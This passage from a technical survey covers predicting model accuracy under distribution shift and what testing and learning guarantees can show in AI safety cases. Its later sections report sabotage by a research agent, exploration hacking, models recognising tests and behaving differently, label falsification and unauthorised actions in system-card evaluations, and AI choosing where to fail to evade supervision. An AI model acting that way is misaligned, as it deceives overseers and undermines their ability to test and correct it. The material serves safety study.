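3. Measure the new model's source accuracy, transform it and read the corresponding target value off the line.
4. Reverse the transform to get the predicted target accuracy.

One CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 88.5% on the old images and 77.5% on the new ones, and another scored 95.9% and 89.7%. As an illustration, the table uses lines through these two models to predict the accuracy of four others.

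| Old accuracy | Prediction without transform | Prediction with probit | Measured new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.6% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| 93.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| 97.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| 98.4% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

The transform matters most for the best model, whose measured accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 94.5% to 96.4%.

The first step requires labelled target data. Anyone who still has the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images can test the next model on them, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points at 95% confidence. With the union bound, the margin is 5.1 points for 1,000 models at once. A trend is more useful when only the published accuracies are available, or for estimating the benefit of a better model before training it.

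### How widely the linear trend holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and looked for such trends under many shifts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source and target | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of its test set | 0.997 |
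| ImageNet and the new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from known and new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| The same photos, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 with random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

Where the trend was precise, changing a model's size, training time or settings, or training it on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 data, moved it along the line but not off it. More source data therefore raised target accuracy, but only to the level that the line gives for the improved source accuracy. Additive bounds cannot express this pattern. They limit the gap between source and target accuracy, so they predict target accuracy precisely only when the two are nearly equal.

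Miller and colleagues found no useful trend on microscope images of breast cancer tissue. Models with a source accuracy of 95% scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the linear trend. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or satellite images followed the same trend as models trained from scratch, but those then trained on the wildlife photos followed a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may help models with photos from new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

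### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues show how a linear trend can arise in a simple model. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. An input has k features and equals the label times a mean vector m, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. If a linear classifier has a weight vector w of length 1, the probit of its accuracy is w·m/σ.

Now suppose the shift multiplies the mean by α, adds a vector of length β in a random direction u, and multiplies the noise by γ. The transformed accuracies then satisfy

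target probit = (α/γ) × source probit + (β/γσ) × (w·u).

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so w·u is typically about 1/√k. All such classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

For α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and k = 100,000, a source accuracy of 95% corresponds to a target accuracy of 87.5%. With 95% probability over the direction of the shift, the actual target accuracy is within about 0.1 percentage points of this value. But if the shift points directly against the classifier's weights, target accuracy falls to 74%.

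The calculation also assumes that the shift preserves the shape of the noise. To test this, Miller and colleagues gave the noise they added to CIFAR-10 images the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### When source and target risk must move together

*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) examines when a lower source risk guarantees a lower target risk. It studies linear models with a ridge penalty under covariate shift, using proportional asymptotics. The simplest version of its theorem assumes that the source inputs are normally distributed, with equal variance in every direction in which they vary.

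In the limit, the learned weights are a multiple of the true weights plus random noise. For classification, the source error depends only on the size of the noise relative to the signal. The shift rescales this ratio by the same factor for every model. If the target has no directions that are absent from the source, the result is

tan(π × target error) = √c × tan(π × source error).

Here c is the average target variance across directions, divided by the same average weighted by the squares of the true coefficients. It exceeds 1 when the target inputs vary most in directions that matter little for the label. With c = 4, a source error of 5% corresponds to a target error of 9.8%, and 10% corresponds to 18.3%. The relation holds for any amount of training data, noise level or ridge penalty, and for a wide range of training losses. LeJeune and colleagues point out that it is very close to linear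 after the probit transform.

Source and target error still rise and fall together when the target has new directions, but these directions add an error that better source performance cannot remove. If they account for a sixth of the variance of the true signal on the target, the target error is 13.4% even when the source error is zero.

For squared error the condition is stricter, because the ridge penalty's shrinkage and the noise contribute separately. Suppose model A has a shrinkage error of 0.08 and a noise error of 0.02 on the source, while model B has 0.02 and 0.09. Model A has the lower total, 0.10 against 0.11. If the shift doubles the shrinkage error and halves the noise error, the totals become 0.17 for A and 0.085 for B, so the ranking reverses. All the models follow one relation only if the shift multiplies both errors by the same factor, that is, if c = 1. The exact linear relation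 that Tripuraneni and colleagues proved for random-feature models also concerns squared error.

The relationship between source and target performance also depends on the performance measure. In simulations by LeJeune and colleagues, source and target classification error moved together, but source and target logistic loss did not, and neither did source and target hinge loss. Selecting models by source logistic loss may therefore favour one with a higher target logistic loss, even under a shift where selection by error rate would work. Replacing the ridge penalty with certain other penalties restricts the guarantee to shifts with c = 1.

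LeJeune and colleagues compared the classification formula with the errors of networks trained to tell odd from even digits on MNIST and then tested on a harder set of handwritten digits. Each type of network needed its own curve, and the formula fitted all of them well except a ResNet50. Two networks with the same source error can therefore have different target errors because they use different features.

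### Label noise and misleading features

The trend between source and target accuracy can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured the MNIST digits so that colour partly predicted whether a digit was below 5, and mislabelled some training images. They trained networks to fit every label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on images where colour was a weaker clue. Networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower target accuracy when there was more.

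The same reversal occurred among more than 400 models trained on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. The reversal required both this clue and the label noise, and it disappeared when the models did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that identify that example but are irrelevant to the task. These features may do little harm on the source distribution but can do much more when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on this harm for linear classifiers.

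Suppose every positive score is at most 1 and each irrelevant feature in use has a weight of size 0.1. Suppose also that the shift moves each feature independently, by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, with a standard deviation of 1. With 40 such features, at least 71% of shifts drawn from this distribution reverse a given positive prediction. With 100 features, at least 99.9% do.

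In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, more data always raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy when labels were noisy. Larger samples contain more wrong labels for a model to memorise. At a noise rate of 1%, there are about 100 in a sample of 10,000 and about 10,000 in a sample of a million. Benign overfitting fails in a similar way under shift, when the target inputs vary more in the directions where the model has fitted noise.

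### Averages that hide reversed trends

A strong positive trend between source and target accuracy can hide a large group of target images on which the trend is negative. Suppose model A has higher source accuracy than model B. On 77% of the target images, A is right 78% of the time and B is right 80% of the time. On the remaining images, A is right 80% of the time and B is right 60% of the time. A then has higher overall target accuracy, 78.5% to 75.4%, but lower accuracy on the larger group.

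Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with an algorithm that selects target examples to make the correlation between source and target accuracy as low as possible. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and used separate models for the search and the final test. The table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

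| Task | Target examples | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding on a chest X-ray | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Animals photographed at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target set and −0.60 within the selected group. It stayed positive in random groups of the same size. It was near zero among the images that the models most often got wrong, so the selected group was not simply the hardest cases.

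An algorithm that searches for a reversed trend is more likely to find one than someone studying an ordinary group of patients. The test on separate models rules out a pattern peculiar to the models used in the search, but it does not show that a hospital would encounter the selected X-rays as a group. In one comparison, 68% of the selected X-rays fell into a category of pleural abnormalities (abnormalities of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% of the whole target set. This difference is statistically significant but too small to identify the group by diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues also used AI models to describe the selected photographs in the other datasets, but the results were inconsistent.

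The choice of benchmarks may also make positive trends look more common than they are. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reliably tests whether a model depends on misleading features. Under those conditions, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks show such a correlation, so success on them is weak evidence that a model would stay accurate if a misleading feature stopped predicting the label.

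### Estimates from unlabelled target data

A fitted trend requires target labels for at least some models. Other methods use only unlabelled target inputs, and many of them rely on the model's confidence. The confidence-threshold method sets a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error rate. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs with confidence below the same threshold. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of source examples and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all source examples, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 18% of target inputs, the estimated target error is 18%.

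Agreement methods compare the predictions of several models. Sanyal and colleagues cite a finding by Baek and others that the rate at which neural networks agree on the source is correlated with the rate at which they agree on the target. This trend can be fitted without labels. It can be used in place of the accuracy trend if the two have the same slope and intercept, but unlabelled data are not enough to confirm that they do.

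*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods by the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance. On the seven object categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this correlation was between 0.68 and 0.92 for agreement and between 0.74 and 0.88 for the confidence threshold. For another method, MaNo, it was only 0.28 to 0.51. Like bounds, these estimates can give a good ranking and still be inaccurate. The confidence-based estimate that Rosenfeld and Garg tested, for example, was usually too low.

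According to *ODP-Bench*, current methods fail on shifts between groups in which some attribute is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the label. In the earlier example, a scanner mark indicates pneumonia at the source hospital but not at the target. A model that relies on the mark is equally confident at both hospitals, so the confidence threshold gives an estimated error of zero when the true error is 50%. Models that all rely on the mark also agree perfectly with one another. A disagreement bound can detect the problem only if the search for a critic finds a model that uses the shadow in the lung instead.

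### Loss-to-loss scaling laws for language models

For language models, researchers fit similar trends to the log loss. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, relate a model's losses on two datasets by the formula

target loss ≈ K × (source loss − E_S)^q + E_T.

E_S and E_T are the losses that a model of unlimited size, trained on unlimited source data, would still have on the two datasets. The researchers first estimate them from separate scaling laws, which describe how each loss falls as model size and training data increase, and then fit K and q.

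They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets of text and code, using between 2 × 10¹⁷ and about 5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model. They then tested the fitted curves on models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the largest of these computing budgets. Most of the curves extrapolated well. But for models trained on ordinary text, reducing the loss on text improved the loss on code less and less, and the estimated limit of the loss on code, E_T, was well above the loss of models trained on code.

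A variant of the formula relates models trained on different datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used it to predict how well a large model would do on multiple-choice tests if trained on a new dataset. They based the prediction on eight small models trained on the new dataset, plus matching small models and one large model trained on the old dataset. The table gives the average relative error of the predicted loss on the correct answers.

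| Test | From training loss on the old data | From test loss on the old data | From the new small models' computing budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

At a loss of 4 nats, a 10% error in the loss changes the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.5. The best method differed between tests, and nobody could have identified it in advance from the fit alone.

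Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 language-model checkpoints to study what determines the curve. Changing the training data moved it substantially. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect within the tested ranges. Even replacing Llama with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, made little difference.

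A Mamba model with 421 million parameters trained on The Pile, a varied collection of text, had an average loss of 3.41 on general text and 4.70 on the downstream tests. A Mamba model of the same size trained on educational web pages had a higher average loss on general text, 3.63, but a lower one on the tests, 3.88. Lower loss on general text is therefore a reliable sign of better test performance only among models trained on the same data.

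The formula fitted less well at high losses, which mostly came from models early in training. A good fit to a model's loss also does not guarantee that the model answers accurately. On the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge, Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted Mamba's loss well even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

### What the trends share with asymptotic theory

A fitted trend and an asymptotic formula can both be accurate without showing where they stop being accurate. Using the formula requires assuming that the sample is large enough, and applying the trend to a better model requires assuming that the line continues.

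Predictions from loss-to-loss laws can depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose the target loss falls from 4.0 to 3.5 as the source loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, and the limiting target loss, E_T, is 2.0. If the limiting source loss, E_S, is 1.5, the fitted curve gives a target loss of 3.04 when the source loss reaches 2.1. If E_S is 2.0, it gives 2.77, although both curves fit the two measurements exactly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise suspect that errors in these limiting losses are the main reason some of their predictions fail, and the likely cause of any failures beyond the tested range.

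Trends can also bend suddenly. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes an abrupt slowdown during language model training, after which the loss follows a line with a different slope on logarithmic scales. If the loss fell by 20% for each tenfold increase in training before the slowdown and by only 5% after it, extending the earlier trend from the bend to 100 times as much training would predict a loss 29% too low.

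*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. The laws' predictions were generally most accurate when the fitted models were close in size to the target model. Results also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in random seed, so several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one.

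Asymptotic theory gives sufficient conditions for its limit, such as a correct model of fixed size, but nobody knows such conditions for most observed trends. The number of models behind a trend can also give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Miller and colleagues tested 1,060 models on one reproduction of CIFAR-10. That is enough to fit a precise line for that shift, but the results amount to only one observation about shifts in general.

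Miller and colleagues list ten pairs of source and target with a linear trend. These pairs were not drawn at random from all possible shifts, and the same researchers found exceptions. Even with random draws, ten successes out of ten would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of shifts lack the trend. In their simple model, the stated probability refers to a shift in a random direction, and the difference between two hospitals need not resemble such a shift. Therefore, however closely a trend fits old shifts, it does not give the probability that it will fail under a new kind of shift.

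## What these guarantees contribute to AI safety arguments

Theorems and tests can put an upper bound on how often an AI system fails on inputs like those in its training or testing. A safety argument also has to cover other inputs, and in some settings even one failure would be too many. The argument must also account for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

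### Asymptotic guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants to base part of such arguments on what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity, produces a system with a specified property. The property usually holds in all but a small fraction ε of cases.

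Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The specified property is that the agent's answers are correct. Training takes the form of a debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims, another estimates the probability of each claim, and a simulated human judge decides the outcome. The safety case rests on four claims:

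1. Training has taught the models to play this game nearly as well as possible.
2. Models that play it this well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε during deployment.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with that error rate.

"Asymptotic" therefore also covers the convergence of training, which is the first claim. Most of the earlier theorems assume that the learner finds the best model for its sample, but here the developer has to show it. Diminishing returns from further training suggest that the models have settled on a strategy, though not necessarily the best one. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, and they do not yet know how to rule it out.

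The second claim is also difficult to establish, because the judge must not make systematic errors and dishonest models must not be able to win with false arguments whose flaws are too hard to find.

We cannot tell from an asymptotic guarantee how much data or training is enough, and large-sample theory has the same limitation when the threshold sample size is unknown. UK AISI wants to combine asymptotic guarantees with other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour and analyses of its internal workings. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

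### What zero failures in testing can show

Testing a finished model requires no assumption about convergence. Suppose a fixed model passes n independent tests. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on p of about 3/n.

For 30,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality would give about 70 in 10,000 because it does not account for the low variance of rare failures. The calculation needs no union bound over models because the model was fixed before testing. If the developer had used the same tests to choose among 1,000 versions, the union bound would raise the limit to 3.3 in 10,000.

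The density-ratio argument for shifted data extends the limit on the failure rate from testing to deployment. If no input is more than 11 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most 11 times the rate in testing.

| Deployment inputs | Limit on the failure rate after 30,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses | Failure-free tests needed to limit these to one |
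|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the tests | 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 | 3 million |
| At most 11 times as likely as in the tests | 11 in 10,000 | Up to 1,100 | 33 million |
| No overlap with the tests | None | No limit | No number is enough |

Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. If 30,000 runs consist of 300 runs in each of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, and none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in new scenarios is about 3%. This is because a model that always fails in 3% of scenarios would have about a 5% chance of encountering none of them in a sample of 100.

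A small change to a scenario can greatly change how often a model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model labelled data for a simulated research project. The model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. If those runs were independent, they would give an upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 on the falsification rate for that prompt. Without the explanation, the model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, about 11 times that limit. These results do not contradict each other, because the two sets of prompts do not overlap. OpenAI likewise warns that zero failures in its own tests of whether the model obeys restrictions do not establish that it will obey them elsewhere.

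### Where the errors fall

An average failure rate does not show which cases fail. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the data distribution, whereas in the worst case for safety, an advanced model chooses where to fail.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each research project and averages one error per 10,000 actions, and successful sabotage takes five errors in the same project. If errors are independent, about 8 projects in 100 million contain five or more. The average would be the same if one project in 50 contained exactly five errors and the rest contained none, but sabotage would then be about 260,000 times as common.

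Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They also propose resetting the agent and its computers after each project, so that errors in different projects cannot combine. Without effective isolation, 50 projects in this example would contain five errors on average, which would be enough for sabotage even if no project had more than one.

Users can also shift the inputs towards those on which a model fails, by searching for prompts that defeat its safeguards. If the search makes those inputs 10,000 times as likely as they were in testing, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate rises to 100%.

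### When a model recognises a test

If the density ratio is at most 11, the limit of 11 in 10,000 holds even for a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests. The cap on the ratio also restricts how well any model can distinguish tests from deployment. If a model classifies 99% of deployment inputs as real use, it must also classify at least 9% of test inputs as real use.

In practice, developers do not know the ratio. They may match the topics and lengths of real requests but overlook an implausible file name that reveals the test. One model may behave differently because of that file name while another does not, so the shift that matters depends on the model as well as the inputs.

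Suppose a model correctly identifies 99.9% of tests as tests and nearly all deployment inputs as real use, and always behaves well when it detects a test. Only about 30 of 30,000 tests then provide evidence of how it behaves in deployment. If it passes all 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its deployment failure rate is about 10%.

OpenAI's system card shows that the model often recognised it was being evaluated. In Apollo's tests, its written reasoning mentioned this in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

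A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks and found 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than with its previous model. The reduction was about 57% when it counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation, so recognition stated in the reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement.

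But a model can represent a situation as a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading, and the model behaved well. In other cases, the model apparently represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. These analyses used an early version of the model and mostly transcripts flagged as concerning, so they do not show how common such cases are. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

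Controlled experiments show that models can behave differently in tests and in deployment even when they don't mention being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to code more often in tests than in deployment. After they removed every detected mention of being tested from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

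Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a similar model and found a partial remedy. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it behave in tests as it would in deployment. Both experiments deliberately created the gap between test and deployment behaviour, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces one.

The direction of the effect also varies. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model that recognises a safety test may refuse harmful requests more often, or comply more often because it treats the task as hypothetical. The measured failure rate can therefore be too low or too high.

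### Continued training on deployment data

One reply to distribution shift is to keep training after deployment. In the proposal of Buhl and colleagues, debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developer updates the model after every k decisions. The model then faces the same incentives in deployment as in training. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, T the number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that remains after successful debate training. Apart from constants, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most

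ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by the number of decisions, T, gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. More decisions shrink the first term but not the second, just as more source data shrink the sampling error but not an additive penalty for shift. With ε′ = 1/10,000 and a million decisions, the second term alone allows as much harm in total as 100 of the worst possible decisions.

The approach assumes that the debates reward the right behaviour on the new inputs, that the model does not avoid exploring, and that a few decisions between updates cannot do serious harm. To make the last assumption plausible, the agent would work in an offline data centre and send out only a research paper, which would have to pass repeated checks. But further training might make the agent more capable, so that fewer bad actions could cause harm. UK AISI's research page *Learning Theory* notes that online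 training bounds only the average case and that single errors can still occur. Online training is therefore not enough where one error could be catastrophic.

### Abstention

A system can also decline to answer when it is uncertain or the input is unfamiliar. Suppose it answers only inputs that are at most 11 times as likely in deployment as in testing. The earlier limit of 1,100 failures in a million uses then holds even if some deployment inputs could never appear in a test, because the system refuses them. This assumes that it can reliably identify which inputs to refuse and that refusing does no serious harm. If 99% of real requests contain some sign that never appears in tests, the system would have to refuse nearly all requests.

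In the debate proposal, the system gives no answer when small changes in the estimated probabilities would change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues point out that this keeps the system safe on such questions but makes it useless if they are common. Refusing difficult inputs also hinders training, because it removes answers the system could have learned from. The *Learning Theory* page lists as an open problem how to let a system abstain while still limiting its total loss.

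Abstaining less often can have a drawback too, because the model may give more incorrect answers. On a test of factual knowledge, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

### Estimating probabilities too low to observe

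30,000 random tests will almost certainly miss a failure that has a probability of one in a billion. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* warns that a system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. They used language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often random text from a specified distribution would make a given token the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion samples to determine the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

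Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often, and corrects for this with density ratios. It can fail if the search finds no input that produces the output. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's internal activity on each sampled input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so it does not need an input that produces the output. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition.

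Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while the independence assumption tends to give estimates that are too high. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, eight steps with a probability of 1/10 each give a total probability of one in 100 million. The method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the model's internal activity well. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, as they might in a safety audit, quadratic logit decomposition could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

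These experiments cover small models and single tokens, whereas serious misbehaviour is likely to involve long outputs or many actions. The methods also need a specified input distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest making it wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. This guarantees overlap, but the density ratio may be very large. If some inputs are a billion times as likely in deployment, limiting the deployment failure rate to one in a million requires a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁵ under the wide distribution. That is a million times lower than the probability of the rarest outputs in either study.
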